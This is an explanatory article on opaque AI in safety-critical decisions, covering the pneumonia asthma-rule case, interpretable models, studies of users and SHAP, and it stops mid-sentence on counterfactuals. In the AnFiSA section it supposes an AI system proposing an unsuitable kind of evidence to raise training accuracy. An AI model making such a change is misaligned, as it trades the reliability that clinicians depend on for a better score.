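# Opaque AI in decisions that affect people's safety: questioning the system and having experts check it

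## What makes an AI decision opaque, and why it matters when people can be hurt

Hospitals, air traffic control centres, child protection agencies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Such a system might estimate how likely a patient is to die, warn a controller about two converging aircraft, or rate the urgency of a report of child abuse. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell, for whatever reason, why the system gave a particular output. Most users are domain experts, such as physicians or air traffic controllers, who are trained in the field the decision belongs to but usually not in AI. The affected person is the patient, passenger or child who bears the result, and often never sees the system.

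Researchers, lawyers and clinicians disagree about how much this opacity matters and what to do about it. Most of their disagreements come up in a medical project from the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the plan to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care costs less and is also safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

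The team trained several kinds of model on the records of past patients. The most accurate was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights during training. Such models are often scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each input a single weight. On another dataset the network scored only about 0.02 higher.

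The team was also testing a model made of if-then rules, which was less accurate but which anyone could read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how this model learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The rule looked odd even to people without medical training, and the researchers took it to the doctors on the project. The doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

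The rule described the records correctly but would have been dangerous in use. The records showed how patients fared after treatment, whereas the hospital wanted to know who needed treatment. Rating an asthmatic patient as low risk supports sending her home, which takes away the care that had made her risk low. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs could use the same pattern without error, so whether the model is right depends on how people use it.

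The neural network had trained on the same data, and the team assumed it had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix that one fault, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients or deleting asthma from the inputs. But they didn't use the network on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had the asthma error too, but in one visible weight, which a person could change by hand from negative to positive.

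Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 items of information on each of 14,199 patients. They fitted a newer kind of model that displays the effect of each input as a graph. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana rates it equal to the best of the old networks. The graphs clearly showed the asthma effect. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, which looked suspicious for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed these two effects, so its researchers had been right to worry about further faults in the data.

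The case is limited as evidence because the network never advised on a real patient, so it caused no harm that could be counted. The evidence that it had learned the asthma pattern is strong but indirect, and the explanation that early and intensive care produced the pattern rests on the doctors' judgement.

### Two activities called "expert validation"

The phrase "expert validation" covers two kinds of check that can fail in opposite ways. System validation measures how a whole system performs against known outcomes, before and during use. The AUC scores above came from a small exercise of this kind. In case review, an expert checks a single output before anyone acts on it. For example, a physician might read "low risk", look at the wheezing patient and admit the patient anyway.

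The network did well in testing because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. Asthmatics in the test set had also received prompt care and survived, so rating them as low risk improved the model's score. More testing on those records would not have revealed the fault. An experiment that withheld the extra care from some asthmatics would have revealed it, but Caruana and colleagues note that altering patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. Physicians reviewing cases would probably have caught the fault, since they know that asthma is dangerous. But a physician who reviews patients one at a time has little chance of noticing that one system errs in eight cases out of a hundred and another in five, because that difference appears only when errors are counted.

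The doctors at the project meeting judged a rule that would have applied to every patient. They could do this because the model was interpretable, meaning that its form was simple enough for a person to follow how inputs produce the output.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three causes in a 2016 analysis, which Besold and Uckelman (2018) summarise in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. The user may lack the training to read code. Or the system may compute in a form and at a scale that human reasoning cannot follow, even when everything is open and the reader is skilled. The pneumonia network had this third kind of opacity, since its makers could inspect every weight and still could not say what it had learned.

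Explanations do not solve the problem of secrecy, because the party that withholds the model can also decide what the explanation reveals. Besold and Uckelman call secrecy hard to solve and add that people may not always want it solved. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat it as a matter for disclosure law. Owners of decision systems usually defend secrecy by claiming trade secrets or by warning that people will game a system they understand. Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators and courts should not take either claim at face value, since an owner may be hiding bias or poor work. They propose that owners disclose error rates, which give away no secrets. If errors affect one group much more than others, or run mostly in one direction, the law would presume that the owner must disclose more, and the owner would have to argue otherwise.

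They also think people overstate technical opacity, because even the owner of an inscrutable model can disclose what data it was trained on and how its designers set it up. That is true, and such disclosure is useful to a regulator, but it would not have been enough in the pneumonia project, whose researchers knew all of this about their own network.

When a decision is opaque to someone because she lacks training, an explanation can help a great deal. Whether a process is opaque depends on the person trying to understand it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the definition philosophers usually start from: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on what she can know from it. It is essentially opaque to her if, given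 her nature, she could never know them all. Code that a physician cannot read is opaque to her in the weaker sense, and a programming course might change that. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes that different people need different explanations. A developer may want to know a model's learned weights, but these are the wrong explanation for most other people.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements of a computation are relevant. If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so nothing is opaque. Nobody can know every step if it is divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Although he is writing about computer simulations,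 his definition suits a hospital better than Humphreys's does. A physician wants to know why a patient was rated low risk, and has no use for a list of multiplications. She can also sensibly say that one model makes the reason harder to find out than another does.

A model's scale and form can also make it opaque. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), people with all the necessary competence may still be unable to examine a full model because it has too many connections and weights. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the user's limitations, so removing those limitations would not help. An explanation can make such a system easier to deal with, but only by leaving out most of the computation. Besold and Uckelman describe a trade-off between how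 closely an explanation matches the model and how easily a person can understand it, and they accept that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth.

When someone's life depends on an AI's output, it matters how faithful the explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is most in doubt for post hoc explanations, which are produced after an opaque model gives its output, either by a separate method or by the model itself. Many of these are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the output. In radiology, they often appear as a heat map laid over the scan. A large language model, which is trained on text and answers in text, can give reasons for its answers in fluent prose. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns against taking this fluency as evidence of understanding. Listeners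 usually infer that a human expert who explains a solution well understands it, but a language model's relation to its own outputs remains opaque.

A user can also question the system, asking why, why not or what if before deciding whether to act on its output. This is called explanation seeking. For example, someone could have entered an asthmatic patient into the pneumonia network twice, once with the asthma and once without. If the predicted risk rose when the asthma was removed, the test would have revealed the hidden pattern, but someone would have had to think of asking about asthma first.

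### Why opacity worries people

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations in medical AI, and found no consensus and no trend towards one over time. The concerns are fairly stable, and none is specific to medicine.

Most directly, opacity keeps the expert from recognising an error. Suppose a physician thinks a patient is in danger and the system rates the risk as low. The system may have accounted for something she overlooked, or it may have made the asthma mistake, and the number alone looks the same in both cases. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If she cannot tell which it is, she may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,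 or she may ignore the system and lose any benefit from it. Supporters of explanations expect them to solve this problem, but the review casts doubt on that, citing findings that clinicians struggle to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

A model's mistake about asthma is repeated in every hospital that installs it, so it can endanger far more patients than one doctor's mistaken belief. Cofone and Strandburg argue that opaque systems can both hide and amplify errors and bias. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines documented cases, including a health risk algorithm, built on cost, that disadvantaged Black patients. Opponents of mandatory explanations reply that bad data corrupt readable models just as easily, and that testing can reveal bias in an opaque one. The pneumonia project supports the point about data, since the asthma error appeared in the rules and in the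 logistic regression too. But readability let people find the error, which testing could not have revealed in that case.

An expert also has information that the system lacks. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data covered medical history, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, but none recorded whether anyone at home would notice the patient getting worse. A physician who knows that the patient lives alone can consider this alongside the system's estimate. Facts already covered by the inputs are harder to combine with the estimate. Altered mental state was one of the inputs, so a physician whose patient is confused cannot tell how much the low score already reflects the confusion. If she adjusts for it, she may count it twice. According to the review, an explanation might make it easier to combine the output with everything else a clinician knows, but she can still do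 so without one. That seems right, though she would be guessing how much weight to give each.

Responsibility is harder to establish. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly assigned to answer for the design, purchase, validation, monitoring and correction of clinical AI, or where the people assigned do not do so in practice. Such a vacuum can exist even where some law applies.

 

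Physicians who use an opaque system may be legally liable for its mistakes, which they have no way to assess, and if they overrule it, they have no reasoning from the system to argue against. A radiologist interprets the picture from an MRI scanner herself, whereas the pneumonia network would have delivered the conclusion. This difference weakens the objection that physicians already rely on scanners whose inner workings they could not explain.

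Opacity can also leave the affected person with no way to contest the decision. Besold and Uckelman give the example of a bank customer who asks why she cannot have a loan and is told that the algorithm said no. That is a reason of sorts, but it doesn't help her understand what happened or give her anything to dispute. Contesting a decision is harder still for an injured person in court. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that the victim has to prove what caused the harm, when even the system's creators, with full access to the code, data and trained model, may be unable to say how these combined to form a decision. The review replies that much of this worry confuses opaque systems with automatic ones, because when a clinician makes the decision, the patient can ask for the clinician's reasons and appeal against them. But a clinician who simply adopted the system's output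 has no reasons of her own to give, so the patient has as little to dispute as the bank customer.

People concerned about these problems have responded in four main ways. Some would allow only interpretable models for these decisions, so that an expert can find an error like the asthma rule before it affects a patient. Others would keep the opaque system and let the expert question it until she knows whether to follow its advice. A third group would rely on validating the system and do without explanations, much as physicians prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A fourth group cares most that a qualified person remains answerable for every decision, however well the system performs in tests.

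## Use only models an expert can read

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma error because one of the models was simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, wants readable models to be the norm. She objects to installing an opaque model and then attaching explanations to it. She argues that the explanations are bound to be wrong somewhere, and that a readable model predicts just as well for many high-stakes tasks.

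### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin is discussing post hoc explanations that are themselves models, simpler than the opaque model they imitate. If the simpler model imitated the opaque one perfectly, it could replace it. So an explanation that is simpler than its model must differ from it in some cases. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one case in ten, and a physician cannot tell whether her patient is one of those cases.

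An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica explained its scores with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

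This argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A statement about one applicant, such as "you would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true. Rudin objects that such statements give the user too little information. A loan officer who knows something that isn't in the database still can't tell how much it should change the decision.

She also worries about data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. When a model uses only three or four facts, the person it assesses can check them all.

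### How the readable models work

The model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to the pneumonia data belongs to a family called generalised additive models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes their predictions as sums of functions that each take a single input. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the usual formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

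Here p is the predicted chance of death, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of dying. The starting value b is the same for everyone. Each x is one input, such as age, and each f is a curve that the computer fits to past cases. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. This is often too rigid because a straight line cannot show a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

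An expert reads the model by finding the patient's value on each graph and adding up the heights of the curves at those points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −3.0, being 80 years old adds 1.0, and asthma adds −0.4. If the other inputs add nothing, the total is −2.4, which converts to a risk of about 8%. A physician who knows why asthma looks protective can change −0.4 to +0.4. That raises this patient's predicted risk to about 17% and leaves predictions for people without asthma unchanged. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) cites one program for making such edits, GAM Changer.

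This kind of edit needs medical judgement, because the corrected model will predict the old records slightly worse. The expert also has to look for other inputs that show the same pattern. For example, if the records list asthma drugs separately, the curve for those drugs may need the same correction.

An additive model cannot represent the effect of a drug that is harmless for most people but dangerous for people with kidney disease, unless someone adds a term that depends on both inputs. A person can still read a few of these two-input terms on a chart, but terms that combine four or five inputs soon become unreadable.

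An integer risk score is simpler still. Physicians have developed hundreds of these scores by hand, but an algorithm can also derive them from data. One such algorithm, RiskSLIM, produced 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in intensive care patients. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, 2HELPS2B adds up points for the patient's seizure history and five patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and a higher total means a greater risk.

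Rudin prints another score that RiskSLIM produced, for the chance that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for passing a higher threshold of arrests, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total corresponds to a risk:

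| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a man leaves prison at 45 with a dozen prior arrests, none under a local ordinance. He gets two points for his arrests and loses one for his age, so his score is 1 and his risk of arrest is 50%. If he were 35, his score would be 2 and his risk 73.1%. His lawyer can see exactly how his age changed the score, can dispute the arrest count, and can point out that the score leaves out whether he has a job waiting. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, so the score is an additive model whose curves are steps.

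The arithmetic is easy, but finding good items and points is not. RiskSLIM searches whole-number weights from −10 to 10 for the combination with the lowest prediction error plus a penalty for every item it uses. Rudin describes a similar search for short lists of if-then rules, which minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. On data from Broward County in Florida, this method produced a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it has error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

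That result is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence against complex models. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. In her view, then, it is opaque because it is secret. Her case against complex models relies on studies in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones predicted arrests about equally well.

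### Why a readable model is likely to exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman also believed that accurate models usually had to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses the Rashomon effect to argue against that belief.

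She argues that no model can predict every pneumonia death, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. Where chance plays a large part, extra complexity mostly fits accidents in the training data, and many models end up with about the same error. Some of these good models will be complicated curves with many other good curves close by, and one of those neighbours is usually smoother and gives nearly the same predictions. So if the set of good models is large, it probably includes some that a person can read.

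Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) add in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that having many good models gives people a choice. An expert can often require a model to meet a further condition without losing accuracy, for instance that the predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement gets worse.

The argument implies that a readable model probably exists, but this isn't guaranteed, and finding one may take a long computer search. The argument also depends on chance affecting the outcome. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving until it makes almost no mistakes. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems like this, and uses this to explain why huge neural networks dominate image and language tasks.

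D'Amour (2021) notes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with indistinguishable test scores can process the data in substantially different ways. A physician who replaces an opaque model with a readable one that scores equally well therefore learns nothing certain about the opaque one. The two models may also stop agreeing when a hospital starts to admit different patients.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

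Rudin's claim is mainly about tables in which each column means something, such as age or blood pressure. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The engineers' comments on readable models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference could still matter in a decision about someone's life.

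Recent comparisons find that readable models often score only slightly lower than opaque ones, but the gap is sometimes larger. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque and three readable models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. An opaque model scored highest on six of the seven. It led the best readable model by 0.02 or less on five of those six, and by 0.064 (0.942 against 0.878) on the other. The closest readable model was usually a new neural network that its own developers consider fully interpretable. Older readable methods sometimes did far worse. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224, while the best opaque model scored 0.638.

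Additive models are a fairer test of Rudin's position than logistic regression. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, ranked at or near the top and clearly beat linear models at predicting quantities. Most methods did about equally well at sorting cases into two classes. The study included no opaque models, so it can help a hospital choose among readable models but cannot show how much accuracy, if any, the hospital loses by ruling out opaque ones. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which they consider strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

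Other researchers do see a trade-off. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer additive models beat the classical ones but often do worse than transformer networks and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of inputs, but finds them competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. That fits the pneumonia data, where the additive model equalled the best of the old networks.

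The opaque models have also improved since Rudin first wrote. *TabArena* (2025) ranked carefully tuned neural networks and boosted trees at the top. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on 51 datasets and placed foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables, near the top. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its head-to-head comparisons. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on problems where chance plays a large part, and that they could not. These results make her claim look too strong for tables in general. But a method can win most of its comparisons by tiny margins, so a high rank doesn't show how many more patients it would classify correctly. It is sensible to test a good additive model on the hospital's own data before paying for anything opaque.

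### Images and free text

Readability has to mean something different for images, because a list of rules about single pixels would be useless to a radiologist. Rudin's main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might match the head to a typical sparrow's head and the throat to a typical throat, then add up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, whereas a heat map is laid over the picture afterwards. In 2018 she reported that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues had built them from.

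Birds are an easier subject than tumours, however, and the network is only partly readable. The user can see which two patches it matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist may not be able to tell why it rates two shadows as similar. Rudin later describes neural networks as dominating vision and language, but she doesn't offer a readable model that is equally accurate.

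Free text can sometimes be converted into a table before a simple model is fitted. The New York data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, and Rudin's team built meaningful columns from such records before fitting simple models. A hospital could do the same with nursing notes. But if it used a large language model to fill in the columns, that earlier step would still be opaque, and someone would have to check the entries against the notes.

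Rudin's proposed law would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would make anyone introducing an opaque model report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under either version, a hospital could keep an opaque scan reader if no readable model performed as well. Rudin has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but her examples come mostly from health records, criminal justice, electricity and credit, where the data fit in tables.

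### Checking what evidence a rule uses

People can read a rule and still miss what is wrong with it, especially in a long list that several people edit. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) propose automating part of the checking. Their system, AnFiSA, helps geneticists search a person's DNA for variants that might cause disease.

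AnFiSA applies a list of rules in order, and the first rule that fits a variant determines whether it is kept. One rule rejects any variant that more than 1% of people carry, since it is too common to cause a rare disease. In a demonstration on public data, the list reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55. For each variant, the software can show every rule it passed and the one that kept or rejected it.

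The new part is a label on each rule that specifies what kind of evidence the rule should use. The label can cover the field of knowledge, whether the evidence concerns a single variant or a whole gene, and how researchers obtained it. Experts wrote a dictionary that classifies more than 100 inputs in the same terms, and the software uses it to check each rule's inputs against its label before any rule runs. Suppose a rule keeps variants that clinical evidence links to disease, and an AI system suggests using a computer's prediction of damage instead because this improves accuracy on the training data. The software rejects the change because a prediction is not clinical evidence.

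The check is currently fairly loose. Each declared kind of evidence needs only one matching input, so a rule can include an unsuitable input as long as it also includes a suitable one. The developers chose this to avoid too many false alarms, and they have not yet built labels that forbid a kind of evidence. The software also cannot check whether a rule is medically sound. A rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would pass, because a patient's medical history is a proper kind of evidence for that decision. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and say that trials still have to measure whether it reduces errors.

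### Whether readers notice a readable model's mistakes

The asthma story suggests that people who can see inside a model will catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone judged the same apartments and saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

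The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made it badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. A second experiment with prices closer to the American average gave the same results.

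In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula. When people saw the warning, the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

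These findings are evidence against the idea that a readable model automatically makes its user a better judge of single cases. They are weaker evidence about physicians, because the participants were not domain experts, they used one kind of model for one task, and nobody's safety depended on the answer. A doctor who sees asthma lowering a risk in a model knows more about asthma than most of these participants knew about property prices.

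Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also defend readable models. They saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, designed the three-bathroom test around that weakness, and note that it would have been harder to find in an opaque model. So the formula helped the people who studied the whole model in advance, but hindered those who had it on the screen as they judged one apartment after another. The doctors in the pneumonia project were like the first group, because they were discussing a rule for all patients. This suggests that experts should read and correct a model before anyone uses it, and that the screen at the bedside may not need to show the formula.

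The researchers suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, having users make their own estimate first, and adding a program that warns of unusual cases. Such a warning would help with an unusual apartment, but probably not with the asthma error. The pneumonia records contained enough asthmatic patients for the model to learn a rule about them, so the program would have been unlikely to flag another as unusual.

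## Let the expert question the system

A physician who disagrees with a colleague about a patient can ask the colleague why. He may have seen a test result that she missed, or misread the chart. Once she knows which, she can usually decide whose view to follow. Supporters of explanation seeking want experts to be able to question an opaque system in the same way, including for tasks such as reading scans, where a readable model may not perform as well.

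Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed doctors, other healthcare workers and policymakers for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*. The interviewees wanted to treat a model as another colleague, one they could hold to account by asking about a particular decision. They strongly preferred a conversation in ordinary language to a fixed explanation.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that helped physicians identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. It applied several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The researchers wanted physicians to be able to hold a dialogue with the program, which was perhaps their main reason for choosing rules over pure statistics. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes one part of the program that collected facts about the patient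 and recommended treatment, and a separate part that explained and justified what the program did.

In one exchange, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed its current goal, which was to determine the category of the organism. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, one of its rules would strongly suggest the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that often live in the gut. Typing WHY again showed why the category was needed, and the physician could continue in this way up to the program's overall goal. Typing HOW and the number of a statement showed how the program had reached that statement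 or would try to reach it.

A program that works by rules can easily produce answers like these. *Explanation*, a University of Texas page on a related system called EMYCIN, describes how. To answer "why", the program finds the rules that lead to the conclusion and reports those whose conditions hold. To answer "why not", it checks the rules that would have led to the conclusion and reports the first condition that failed.

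Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. This is a modest aim, since physicians can also accept a program that is wrong. A physician who kept questioning MYCIN eventually reached a rule it could not justify. For example, one rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight because the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. The rule did not include that reason, so a reader who didn't already know it could not judge whether a dangerous infection warranted an exception. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues more generally that such rules condense knowledge about disease, and that only this knowledge can support them.

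This gap affected students most. Researchers who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN were surprised by how little its explanations helped learners. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) were soon working on explanations suited to different types of user.

### What people ask and how a system can answer

A neural network has no list of rules to look up, so answering the same questions requires other methods. It also helps to know what people mean when they ask "why". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2019) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, typically the one they had expected.

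Suppose a system suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient. A physician who asks why may mean "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?" or "why pneumonia rather than nothing serious?" Breathlessness helps answer the second question but not the first, because heart failure also causes it. Miller also found that when people explain something, they pick out one or two causes, depending on what the listener already knows. A chart with the weight of every input doesn't compare pneumonia with the alternative the physician has in mind, or pick out the causes that physician needs to hear.

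Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, listed 20 kinds of information that a clinician might want from a system that supports the diagnosis of children, including evidence against the diagnosis and similar cases. They asked experienced paediatricians how important each kind was in several situations, such as explaining a diagnosis to a colleague who disagrees. They suggest that when a clinician disagrees with the system, information that helps her find the cause may be especially useful.

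Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, include how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else among the questions that explanations can address. Users of a safety-critical system also need to ask about its certainty, its data and its failures. Each question calls for a different method:

| Question | Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
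| Why this output? | Feature attribution | Each input's share of the output |
| Why this rather than that? | Contrastive explanation | The inputs that favour one output over the other |
| What if this input were different? | Running the model again | A new output |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | A small change that would alter the output |
| How sure is it? | A probability checked against outcomes | How often similar predictions come true |
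| What data did it learn from? | Documentation | Which patients the developers included and left out |
| When does it fail? | Test results for separate groups | Where errors are common |

A program can compute an attribution or a counterfactual from the model alone, but answering questions about certainty and failure requires someone to have tested the system first. A predicted risk of 40% means little unless about 40 in every 100 patients with that score deteriorate.

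Asking about a system's data can matter more than asking why it gave a particular output. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) describes how other researchers applied it to choosing a patient's first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. An attribution would have shown which facts about the patient raised her estimated risk, and it could have looked sensible. Asking which patients the tool was meant for would have exposed the mistake.

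### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution method for data in tables, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. He wanted to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout.

Imagine a system that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within eight hours, using only her breathing rate, blood pressure and age. The average prediction is 10%. An 82-year-old woman with fast breathing and low blood pressure gets 40%, so the method has to divide the extra 30 percentage points among her three inputs. To do this, it needs to know what the model would predict without some of them. The model can't run with an input missing, so the method fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. With invented numbers, the predictions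 might be:

| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Breathing | 20% |
| Blood pressure | 16% |
| Age | 12% |
| Breathing and blood pressure | 36% |
| Breathing and age | 24% |
| Blood pressure and age | 18% |
| All three | 40% |

Breathing adds 10 points if it comes first, taking the risk from 10% to 20%. If blood pressure is already known, breathing adds 20 points, from 16% to 36%. Since no order is more correct than another, the method tries all six and takes the average:

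| Order | Breathing | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, blood pressure, age | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Breathing, age, blood pressure | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Blood pressure, breathing, age | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Blood pressure, age, breathing | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Age, breathing, blood pressure | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Age, blood pressure, breathing | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average** | **16** | **11** | **3** |

The physician would see "breathing +16, blood pressure +11, age +3", which adds up to the 30 points. For n inputs, the share of input i is

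φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs without i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data could form about 70 trillion sets, so practical programs estimate each input's share or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

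The three shares don't show that two of the inputs interact, which a physician might want to know. Fast breathing alone raises the risk by 10 points and low blood pressure alone by 6, but together they raise it by 26. The method splits the 10 extra points between the two inputs, so the chart would look the same if fast breathing always added 16 points, whatever the blood pressure.

### Giving the smallest change that would matter

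A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. If the system sounds an alert at 30%, an explanation for the same patient might read: "If her systolic blood pressure had been 104 instead of 88, her risk would have been 29% and there would have been no alert." To find one, a program searches for a set of inputs x′ that solves

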